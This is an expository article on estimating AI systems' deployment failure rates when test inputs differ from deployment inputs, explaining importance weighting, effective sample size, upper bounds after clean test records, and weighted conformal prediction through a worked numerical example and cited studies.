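# Estimating AI failure rates when deployment inputs differ from test inputs: importance weighting and weighted conformal prediction

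## Why can a measured failure rate be wrong for deployment?

Before an AI system goes into use, developers and outside evaluators usually run it on a set of test inputs and count how often it fails. This gives an estimate of the system's failure rate, which is the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as the system, and the mix in a test set seldom matches the mix that users later send. As a result, the measured rate can be badly wrong for deployment even if the system is unchanged and the count was correct.

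Statisticians have two standard corrections for the difference between test and deployment inputs. Importance weighting estimates the deployment failure rate by averaging the test results, weighting each one by how many times as common its input is in deployment as in testing. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to set a threshold that should keep the failure rate below a chosen level.

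The test distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs on which the evaluator tested the system and knows the outcomes. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use, usually without anyone recording whether it failed. The function f(x) is the chance that the system fails on input x, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because many systems answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The failure rate under each distribution is the average of f over inputs from that distribution, with the same f for both. Most of the research literature calls Q the "test" distribution and P the "training" distribution, and some papers swap the letters, so their formulas need translating into this notation.

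### One system, two failure rates

An example shows how far apart the two averages can be. The input mix comes from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026); the failure rates are illustrative. Suppose type A prompts make up 0.05% of the test distribution. In deployment, 99% of prompts are drawn from the test distribution and the other 1% are always type A. Type A therefore makes up 1.05% of deployment prompts (1% plus 99% of 0.05%). The system fails on 20% of type A prompts and on 0.01% of all others.

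| | Type A | Everything else | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test prompts (P) | 0.05% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Share of deployment prompts (Q) | 1.05% | 98.95% | 100% |
| Chance of failure on a prompt | 20% | 0.01% | |
| Contribution to the failure rate under P | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Contribution to the failure rate under Q | 0.21% | 0.01% | 0.22% |

The failure rate is eleven times higher in deployment, and the whole increase comes from about 1% of the traffic. Type A accounts for half of the failures under P and for about 95% of them under Q.

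The measured failure rate can also be too high. If an evaluator filled half of the test set with type A prompts because they are known to cause trouble, the measured rate would be about 10%, or about 45 times the deployment rate. Many safety evaluations are more like this second test set than the first.

The same thing happens with real data. Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a set of answers, or an interval if the prediction is a number, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the method achieves this coverage with any model, however poor, and any amount of data, as long as the old cases and the new one are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate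 Shift*, tested what happens when the distribution changes. They took 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, fitted a linear regression to a quarter of them, and used another quarter to set intervals with a target coverage of 90%. On the remaining half, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time, averaged over 5,000 random splits. The researchers then resampled that half to favour low sound frequencies and high values of one thickness measurement, and average coverage fell to 82.2%. If a miss counts as a failure, the failure rate rose from 9.8% to 17.8%, with the same regression, interval width and pool of measurements. It rose because the resampling selected more of the inputs on which the model's errors were large.

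### What changes and what stays fixed

Both examples are cases of covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The mix of inputs changes, so P and Q differ, but the chance of failure on any given input, f, stays the same.

Under label shift, sometimes called target shift, the mix of true outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Under concept shift, the chance of failure on a given input changes, for example because a new law changes the correct answer to a legal question.

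Both corrections assume covariate shift, which is a strong assumption because it has to hold for the inputs as the evaluator describes them. Suppose the evaluator records only the topic of each prompt, and deployment users ask harder questions within each topic. The chance of failure on a given topic is then higher in deployment than in testing, so covariate shift fails at the level of topics even if it holds for the full text. The running example avoids this problem because it is set up so that type A prompts have the same composition in deployment as in testing.

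### The density ratio

The density ratio w(x), also called the likelihood ratio or importance weight, is how many times as common input x is in deployment as in testing. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities (or, for continuous inputs, the densities) of x under P and Q, then w(x) = q(x)/p(x). In the running example, w is 1.05%/0.05%, or about 21, for type A inputs and 0.99 for all others.

For any quantity h, the average over Q equals the average over P of h multiplied by w:

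E_Q[h] = E_P[w · h]

Here E_Q and E_P are averages over the two distributions. When h depends only on the input, the right-hand side is the sum of p(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · h(x) over all inputs. The p(x) terms cancel, leaving the sum of q(x) · h(x), which equals the left-hand side.

Failures take one more step, because whether the system fails depends on the outcome as well as the input. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the derivation line by line. Under P, the joint probability of an input and an outcome is p(x) times the probability of that outcome given x. Multiplying by w replaces p(x) with q(x) and leaves the second factor unchanged. The product is the correct joint probability under Q only if the probability of the outcome given x is the same in deployment. This is the only place where the argument uses covariate shift. If the chance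 of failure on a given input has changed, the weighted average gives the failure rate the system would have had on the deployment mix under the old chances.

In the running example, the identity gives a deployment failure rate of 0.05% × 20.99 × 20% for type A plus 99.95% × 0.99 × 0.01% for the rest, which is 0.22%. Testing could measure both failure chances in this sum. Setting h equal to 1 everywhere shows that w must average exactly 1 over P. This gives a check on estimated ratios, because if they average 3 over a large test sample, some of them must be wrong.

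Dividing by p(x) requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. This condition, called overlap, means that every kind of input found in deployment also had some chance of appearing in testing. Without it, some deployment inputs would have no test results to reweight. Test inputs that never occur in deployment are not a problem, since they get a weight of zero. Overlap is a condition on the distributions, so a particular test set can still lack some kinds of deployment input. The running example satisfies overlap, yet a random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 61% chance of containing no type A prompts.

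### How much a clean test record is worth

When there is no shift, the best possible test result is zero failures in n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives nearly 3/n, so zero failures in n tests puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for n above 30.

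Sheahan and Carroll (2026) graded about 100,000 responses per model in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They note that a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once among that many responses. A sample of that size would probably miss much rarer failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of one million would probably miss. The chance of catching it is about 10%.

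The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts were drawn from. In the running example, 10,000 test prompts produce no failures about 14% of the time, and an evaluator who saw that result would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This is correct for the test distribution P, where the true rate is 0.02%, but the deployment rate is 0.22%, about seven times the bound. If the 10,000 prompts had come from the deployment distribution Q, they would have produced 22 failures on average, and seeing none would have been almost impossible.

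Testing on more prompts from P narrows the bound without moving it towards the deployment rate. It also adds type A prompts, which any reweighting has to rely on, but only slowly. A test set of 10,000 prompts contains about five of them, and in more than a third of such test sets, none of the type A prompts leads to a failure. With so few type A prompts, weighted estimates are noisy.

### Where the idea comes from

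Survey statisticians faced this problem first. A survey often gives some households a much better chance of selection than others, so a plain average of the replies misrepresents the population. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) introduced what is now the standard remedy, weighting each reply by the inverse of its chance of selection. A household with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 households, and one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. The density ratio weights test inputs in the same way, with the deployment distribution in place of the population.

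*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied the weights to fitting statistical models. When the model has the wrong form, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the input's density in the population to its density in the observations. When the model has the right form, equal weights are best, because a correct model fitted on one mix of inputs is also correct on another. This exception doesn't apply to a plain average of test results, which involves no model of how failure depends on the input and so estimates the failure rate only for the mix of inputs tested. Later work used the weights for evaluation, and Kimura and Hino describe a weighted form of cross-validation from 2007 that gives an almost unbiased estimate of a model's error under covariate shift.

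Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. Tibshirani and colleagues added density ratios to it in 2019. As far as they knew, nobody had corrected distribution-free prediction intervals for covariate shift before.

### What an evaluator has to work with

For language models, there is direct evidence that the choice of test prompts affects how well failure rates can be predicted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the failure rates in those replies to forecast the newer model's rates after release. They compared these forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of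 some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The representative sample predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in only 7, barely better than chance. The gap is wide, although 13 cases is a small number.

Ordinary drift in user traffic caused smaller errors. Williams and colleagues kept the model and the replay set-up fixed and changed only the source of the conversations, from the previous model's deployment to the new model's. They estimate that with a perfect replay set-up, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The input mix therefore seems to matter a great deal when someone has picked the test prompts for difficulty, but less when they come from the previous model's traffic.

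A developer in this position has test prompts with graded outcomes and many deployment prompts with no grades. Outsiders often lack the deployment prompts. Sheahan and Carroll, who point out that companies usually cannot share private conversations, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations that volunteers agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reports that forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were far worse for failures connected with tool use and long-running tasks, which are largely absent from the dataset.

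The theory often takes the density ratio w as given, and the method in Tibshirani et al. needs it only up to a constant factor. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know w and has to estimate it by comparing the test prompts with the deployment prompts. In the running example, type A prompts appear five times in 10,000 test prompts and about 105 times in 10,000 deployment prompts, and the evaluator has to notice this difference without being told that type A exists.

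## How does reweighting test results estimate the deployment failure rate?

The deployment average of any quantity equals the test average of w times that quantity, so an evaluator can estimate the deployment failure rate, θ, from tests on inputs from P. In the running example, θ is 0.22%. Suppose the evaluator has run n independent tests and knows the density ratio exactly. Let w_i be the ratio for the i-th test input, and let Z_i be 1 if the system failed on that input and 0 if it didn't.

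### The two estimates

The plain importance-weighted estimate is the average of the weighted failures:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i Z_i

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

θ̃ = Σ w_i Z_i / Σ w_i

Only failures add to the numerators. With 10,000 tests in the running example, each type A failure adds 20.99/10,000, or 0.21 percentage points, to the plain estimate. Any other failure adds about 0.01 points.

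The plain estimate is unbiased. Each term has mean E_P[w · f] = θ, so the estimate would average θ over many repetitions of the test. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias because it divides one random quantity by another. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias is negligible in large samples but can be serious in small ones. In the running example, the usual approximation puts the bias at −0.0004 percentage points, far smaller than the standard error of 0.21 points.

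Self-normalising needs the ratios only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. It also usually gives a steadier estimate. When a sample has too many high-ratio inputs, both the numerator and the denominator go up, and the division cancels part of the error. For example, if a system fails on every input, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 100% for any test set. The plain estimate is the average weight in the sample, which is 99% if the 10,000 tests happen to include no type A prompts and 101% if they include ten.

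### How noisy they are

The variance of an average is the variance of a single term divided by n. Since Z is 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the formula that Chatterjee and Diaconis give for the plain estimate becomes

Var(θ̂) = (E_P[w² · Z] − θ²) / n

For the self-normalised estimate there is only an approximation, which Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, obtains from a Taylor expansion:

Var(θ̃) ≈ E_P[w² · (Z − θ)²] / n

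Let a be the average density ratio over all deployment inputs, and a_F the average over only the deployment inputs on which the system fails. The variance of the plain estimate minus that of the self-normalised estimate is θ² · (2a_F − a − 1)/n, so self-normalising helps when 2a_F is greater than a + 1. If failures are unrelated to the ratio, a_F equals a, which is never below 1, so the self-normalised estimate is at least as good. If failures occur mostly on inputs with low ratios, the plain estimate can have the lower variance. Elvira and colleagues say that neither estimate is better in every case.

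The factor θ² makes the difference negligible when failures are rare. In the running example, the standard error is 0.2101 percentage points for the plain estimate and 0.2097 for the self-normalised one. The rest of the calculations use the plain estimate.

Both standard errors are nearly as large as the rate itself because of the term E_P[w² · Z]. Type A prompts contribute 0.05% × 20.99² × 20%, or 0.04406, to this term, and all other prompts contribute 99.95% × 0.99² × 0.01%, or 0.0001. Type A therefore accounts for 99.8% of the total, even though it produces only half of the failures in testing. Dividing the total by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.21 percentage points.

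About five of every 10,000 tests use type A prompts, and about one of those five fails. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the actual number of type A failures is zero, one or two.

| Type A failures in 10,000 tests | Probability | Plain estimate, with one other failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.22% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.43% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.64% or more |

These possibilities average out to the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased. The 37% chance of an estimate near 0.01% is the most worrying, because nothing in the data would look wrong. With one ordinary failure and no type A failure, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.01 percentage points and report a 95% interval reaching up to about 0.03%. The true rate is more than seven times that. Owen warns in a related setting that the estimated variance is typically correlated with the estimate.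 Here, that correlation makes the estimates that are too low look the most precise. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, contains the true rate in only about 63% of test sets.

Estimates from smaller tests are even more lopsided, meaning that they are usually too low but occasionally far too high. With 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance of seeing no type A failure. The estimate is then usually zero, or about 0.1% if there is one ordinary failure. If there is a type A failure, the estimate is at least 2.1%, which is nearly ten times the true rate. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which various importance-weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. This lopsidedness would produce that pattern, although it may not be the only cause.

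### The effective sample size

Evaluators often summarise the cost of weighting with the effective sample size, a rough count of the unweighted samples that a weighted sample is worth. The derivation starts from the variance of the self-normalised estimate, rewritten as an average over deployment inputs:

E_P[w² · (Z − θ)²] = E_Q[w · (Z − θ)²]

Suppose that under Q the ratio w is unrelated to (Z − θ)². The average of their product is then the product of their averages, E_Q[w] · θ(1 − θ). Drawing the n tests directly from Q would have given a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n, so weighting multiplies the variance by E_Q[w], which equals E_P[w²]. The n weighted tests therefore give the same variance as n/E_P[w²] unweighted tests drawn from Q.

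The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared density ratio under P, minus one. Since w averages 1 under P, this is also the variance of w. The effective sample size is therefore approximately

n / (1 + χ²)

To calculate the effective sample size from a sample, the evaluator replaces both averages with sample averages, which gives (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². The result always lies between 1 and n.

In the running example, E_P[w²] is 0.05% × 440.6 + 99.95% × 0.98, which is 1.20. The chi-squared divergence is therefore 0.20, and the effective sample size is 10,000/1.20, or about 8,300. This effective sample size overstates the precision of the estimate. The actual standard error is four times the roughly 0.05 percentage points that 8,300 unweighted deployment tests would give, and matches what about 500 such tests would give.

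The derivation relies on the false assumption that the ratio and the outcome are unrelated. They are closely related, because about 95% of deployment failures are on type A prompts, which have a ratio of 21. Elvira and colleagues write out the remainder that the standard derivation drops at this step, E_Q[(w − E_Q[w]) · (Z − θ)²], which makes up 94% of the variance in the running example.

The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, so its result doesn't depend on where a system fails. Suppose a second system had the same 0.22% deployment failure rate but no failures on type A prompts. The effective sample size would still be 8,300, but the standard error would fall to 0.047 percentage points, slightly lower than with 10,000 tests drawn from deployment.

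The effective sample size can also be higher for a less informative test set. It is about 7,200 for a test set with ten type A prompts, 8,300 for one with the expected five, and the full 10,000 for one with none. About 0.7% of test sets have no type A prompts, and these provide no information about the inputs that cause most deployment failures.

The effective sample size is sometimes far too pessimistic. Owen describes a simulation used to estimate the chance that a software project planned to take 15 days would take more than 70. Lengthening the simulated duration of four critical tasks and reweighting the results gave an estimate of 0.0032%. The effective sample size was only about 7,500 out of 200,000 runs, yet the estimate's variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with ordinary simulation, because so many of the weighted runs took more than 70 days.

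Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that takes account of the outcome. It replaces each weight with the weight multiplied by the size of the quantity being averaged. For failure rates this leaves only the failures:

(sum of w over the failures)² / (sum of w² over the failures)

This in effect counts failures rather than tests. When failures are rare, the relative error (the estimated standard error divided by the estimate) is about one over the square root of this count. A sample with one type A failure and one other has an effective count of about 1.1 and a relative error of about 96%, and an evaluator can see from this that the result rests on a single event. Ten thousand tests from deployment would have given a relative error of about 21%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 45,000 tests from Q or 914,000 from P.

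The effective count still can't reveal failures that the sample missed. In the unlucky 37% of cases, it only counts the ordinary failures.

### When no test fails

In the 14% of cases where the 10,000 tests produce no failures, both weighted estimates are zero whatever the weights. The estimated variance is also zero, so the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Tests often find no failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe training a language model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically gave no failures for either the trained model or the original. The researchers could put an upper limit on each rate, but they needed a few hundred thousand runs to tell whether the training had helped. They also mention an evaluation that found no misgrading in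 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with a misgrading rate of up to 0.11% on runs of the same kind. Setting a limit for a different mix of runs requires the density ratios.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat estimates of zero as a failure of the estimation method. They tested several methods on small language models, and the methods that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily than overestimates. That penalty seems right for a safety evaluation, and it is a reason to report an upper limit instead of an estimate of zero.

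The simplest upper limit uses B, the largest density ratio. Since w is never more than B, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the failure rate under P, to which the 3/n rule applies. The limit is

B × 3/n = 20.99 × 0.03% = 0.63%

B has to be the largest ratio that any input could have, which may be larger than any ratio in the sample. In a test set with no type A prompts, the largest observed ratio is 0.99, and using it as B would give a false limit of 0.03%.

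Another approach is to limit the two groups separately. The evaluator can tell them apart because they have different ratios. The 3/n approximation is too rough for five tests, so the calculation for type A needs the exact formula. The failure chance at which five clean tests have a 5% probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. For the other 9,995 tests the limit is 0.03%. Weighting each by its share of deployment gives

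1.05% × 45% + 98.95% × 0.03% ≈ 0.50%

Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with about 90% confidence. Raising each to 97.5% to get 95% overall gives a limit of 0.58%, only slightly better than the crude limit.

The evaluator can get a better limit by finding the pair of failure chances, one for type A prompts and one for all others, that makes the deployment failure rate as high as possible while leaving at least a 5% probability of seeing no failures in testing. In the worst pair, type A prompts fail 45% of the time and other prompts never fail, which gives a limit of 0.47% with the full 95% confidence.

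All of these limits are above the true rate of 0.22%, whereas the unweighted rule's limit of 0.03% is below it. Almost all of each weighted limit comes from type A, and five tests without a failure tell us very little about that type's failure rate.

### Confidence intervals for weighted outcomes

Once there are some failures, the evaluator needs an interval that works for weighted outcomes. Exact binomial intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, apply to counts of failures, whereas the terms w_i Z_i can take many values. If B is known, the evaluator can divide each term by B to get numbers between 0 and 1, use one of several intervals for their average that are valid at any sample size, and multiply the result by B. These intervals suit the plain estimate but not the self-normalised one, which isn't an average of independent terms.

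The oldest of them, from Hoeffding's inequality, allows for the worst possible variance, so even with no failures its upper limit in the running example is 26%, too high to be useful.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the variance in the data instead. The version in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) needs independent outcomes with a known range. If V is the sample variance of the scaled outcomes and δ is the permitted chance of error, the upper limit on their mean is

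sample mean + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The middle term is small when the outcomes vary little. The last term doesn't depend on the outcomes, so the limit stays above zero even when every outcome is zero. After 10,000 tests without a failure, with δ = 5%, the limit is 0.086%, and multiplying it by B gives 1.8%.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) builds confidence intervals from imaginary gambling games. For each candidate value m of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each outcome in turn, at odds that would be fair if the mean were m. If the mean is m, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever having 20 units. The 95% interval therefore consists of the values of m for which the gambler hasn't reached 20 units.

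If every test is clean, a gambler who bets all their money against a failure each time multiplies it by 1/(1 − m) per test and reaches 20 units when (1 − m)^n falls to 5%. This is the 3/n rule again, and multiplying by B gives a limit of 0.63%. But this gambler would lose everything at the first type A failure. Betting half the money each time avoids this but raises the limit to about 1.3%.

Betting intervals also need a known range, but they don't require independent outcomes. They only require that the expected value of the next outcome, given all earlier results, is always the same. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also construct versions that remain valid no matter when the evaluator stops, so the evaluator can check the results after each batch of tests and stop once the limit is low enough. A binomial or Bernstein interval for a fixed sample size may not be valid if the evaluator does this.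 *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proves that in large samples betting intervals are narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals.

| Method, after 10,000 tests without a failure | Upper limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n without weights (valid only for P) | 0.03% | 95% |
| Worst case given the number of tests in each group | 0.47% | 95% |
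| Type A and the rest separately | 0.50% | 90% |
| B × 3/n | 0.63% | 95% |
| Betting half of the money each time | 1.3% | 95% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.8% | 95% |
| Hoeffding | 26% | 95% |

After a clean record, no method that uses only the value of B can justify an upper limit below 0.63%. Suppose the scaled outcomes equal 1 with a probability just under 3/n and are otherwise 0. The weighted mean is then just under 3B/n, and the chance of a clean record is slightly more than 5%. A method that responded to a clean record with an upper limit below that mean would be wrong more than 5% of the time. The two results in the table that are below 0.63% also use the number of tests in each group.

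If the ratios have no upper limit, none of these intervals applies directly and the variance may be infinite, so many evaluators clip large ratios.

### Testing more where it counts

The most efficient way to improve the estimate is to run more tests on the inputs that contribute most to it. Suppose the evaluator adds 500 type A prompts, drawn in the same mix as in deployment, and none causes a failure. Type A now has 505 tests without a failure, so its failure rate is below 0.59% with 95% confidence. Multiplying this bound by type A's 1.05% share of deployment gives 0.006%, compared with 0.47% before. Adding the 0.03% for all other inputs gives a total of about 0.036%, at the same joint confidence of 90%. Random sampling from P would take about a million more tests to supply 500 type A prompts.

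The extra tests change the test distribution, so the evaluator has to recalculate the ratios. Type A now makes up 505 of 10,500 tests, or 4.8%, and its ratio falls from 21 to 0.22. The largest ratio, B, is now the 1.04 for all other inputs, so even the crude 95% confidence limit, B × 3/n, falls to 0.03%.

In the running example, type A prompts fail 20% of the time, so testing 500 more of them would produce about 100 failures, and the evaluator would discover the problem. Adding these 5% more tests would reduce the standard error of the estimate from 0.21 to 0.021 percentage points. With a fixed budget of 10,000 tests, the best split puts about 30% of them on type A and reduces the standard error to 0.014 points.

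To do this, the evaluator has to know which inputs the model tends to fail on. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used an algorithm to search for them. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, to estimate how often three language models failed on a randomly chosen variant. A model failed if its majority answer over several attempts was wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

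The algorithm starts with random variants, records which values appear in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it uses the plain weighted estimate to calculate the overall failure rate. For the final estimate, the researchers also mixed in a fixed share of ordinary random variants, a technique called defensive sampling. If this share is 10%, the ratio of a variant's probability in the target distribution to its probability in the tests can't exceed 10.

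In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an interval of the same width, but most of the gains were much smaller. There was almost no gain for the same model on a problem where it failed 2.6% of the time, because the failures were more spread out. When the algorithm never finds a failure, its sampling stays uniform and all the ratios stay at 1, so Kim and colleagues could use an exact binomial limit. For a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

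A search for failures can find one kind and miss another. In an example from Owen, two regions of failure are equally likely. A similar algorithm moved towards one of them over ten rounds of 1,000 samples, and its final estimate was about half the true probability. Defensive sampling keeps the ratios bounded here, but it finds the second region only as fast as ordinary random sampling does.

Reweighting also works for a model's responses. An evaluator keeps the prompt fixed, samples from an altered model that is more likely to give bad responses, and weights each response by its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares such estimates from 1,000 responses with direct counts from 10,000 on a benchmark of harmful requests, and the two agree for most requests. Reichherzer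 and colleagues made failures more common by reversing the changes that safety training had made to the model's word probabilities, and continuing past the point where the training was undone. They then estimated failure rates both by reweighting and by extrapolation, which measures how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the alteration and projects the trend back to the models before and after safety training. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code, where all the failures took the same form. It was sometimes far off for longer functions, which could fail in several ways that the altered model didn't always reproduce, and extrapolation did better there.

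## How does weighted conformal prediction hold a failure rate below a chosen level?

Importance weighting estimates how often a system will fail if nobody changes it. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, α, and makes the system's answers less specific until they fail no more often than that. For example, a medical model might return a set of three possible diagnoses instead of one. A failure here means the set doesn't contain the correct answer.

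### Ordinary split conformal prediction

The ordinary version assumes that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. The most common form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fix a rule for calculating a nonconformity score, s(x, y), which is higher the worse the answer y fits the model's prediction for input x. For numerical predictions it is often the distance between y and the prediction.
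2. Calculate the score of the true outcome for each of n labelled examples that played no part in training the model. These examples are the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the allowed failure rate is 0.4. The threshold's position in this list is (1 − 0.4) × (5 + 1) = 3.6, which rounds up to 4, so the threshold is the fourth-smallest score, 0.7.

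The formula uses n + 1 because the new input also has a score, which is still unknown. Equivalently, we can add a sixth score of infinity, the worst possible value, and set the threshold at the lowest score that has at least 60% of the six at or below it. Without the extra point, the threshold would be 0.4, and the new score would be at or below it only half the time. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a similar example with ten scores and a 90% target. The plain 90% quantile is the ninth-lowest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Adding the point at infinity moves the threshold to the tenth-lowest score and raises coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

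If the position is greater than n, the threshold is infinite and the system returns every possible answer. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 9 calibration examples for an allowed failure rate of 10%, and at least 999 for a rate of 0.1%.

The coverage guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that any order of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so in the example it has a 4/6 chance of being one of the four lowest. It is one of the four lowest exactly when it is no higher than the fourth lowest of the other five, so the evaluator can check this without knowing its exact rank. Coverage is therefore 67%, above the 60% target. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1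 − α + 1/(n + 1).

A poor model produces high scores, which lead to a high threshold and large sets. The scoring rule also affects their size, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing the rule the most important decision in using the method.

The threshold also has a simple interpretation as a failure rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, count the new input as a failure and choose the lowest threshold at which

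(calibration failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In the example, a threshold of 0.7 gives one calibration failure and a padded failure rate of 2/6, or 33%. A threshold of 0.4 gives 3/6, which is too high. The same approach works for other measures of harm, as long as the harm has an upper limit and never increases when the developer chooses a more cautious setting. The researchers tested this on a model that outlines polyps in medical images. They set it to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average, and it missed 9.87%. If a more cautious setting can cause new failures, the guarantee no longer holds, and they show that the average harm can be almost as high as its upper limit.

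### Adding the density ratios

When the calibration inputs come from P and the new input comes from Q, the new score's possible ranks are no longer equally likely. If hard inputs are more common in deployment than in testing, the new score tends to be higher than the calibration scores, and the ordinary threshold is too low.

Tibshirani and colleagues keep the same procedure but give each score a share of the total, or mass, proportional to its density ratio. For a new input x, the calibration score s_i has mass

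p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

and the point at infinity has the new input's own share:

p_∞ = w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

The sums are over the calibration set. The threshold is the lowest score for which the total mass of scores at or below it is at least 1 − α. If all the ratios are equal, each mass is 1/(n + 1) and the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

The next table uses the same five scores with an allowed failure rate of 0.4. In the two weighted columns, the calibration inputs have ratios of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. Each figure is the total mass at or below that score, and the threshold is the lowest score at which the total reaches 60%.

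| Score | Unweighted | Weighted, new input has w = 1 | Weighted, new input has w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 90% | 47% |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Threshold** | **0.7** | **0.9** | **Infinity** |

If the new input has weight 1, half of the mass is on the highest calibration score, so the threshold rises to 0.9. If it has weight 10, more than half of the mass is at infinity, so no finite threshold has 60% of the mass at or below it, and the system returns every answer. The threshold therefore depends on the new input's density ratio, whereas the ordinary method uses one threshold for all inputs.

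### Why the weighted threshold works

Without a shift, if someone shuffles the n calibration examples together with the new example, including its true outcome, each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the new one.

With a shift, the probability of any particular arrangement is the product of the P-densities of the n examples in the calibration positions and the Q-density of the one in the new position. Since q = w · p, this equals the product of all n + 1 P-densities, multiplied by the density ratio of the example in the new position. The product of P-densities is the same for every arrangement, so only the ratio matters:

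Pr(example i is the new one) = w(x_i) / (sum of w over all n + 1 examples)

In the middle column of the table, for instance, the example with weight 5 has a 5/10 chance of being the one from deployment.

The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted distribution of all n + 1 scores. A random draw from any distribution is at or below that distribution's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every set of n + 1 examples, so it also holds on average. The evaluator doesn't know the new score, but replacing it with infinity when computing the threshold doesn't change whether the actual score is within the threshold, for the same reason as in the unweighted case.

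Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. It requires the joint density of the data to be a product of one weight function for each example and a factor that doesn't depend on the examples' order. The argument uses densities of an input together with its outcome, and their ratio reduces to w(x) only under covariate shift.

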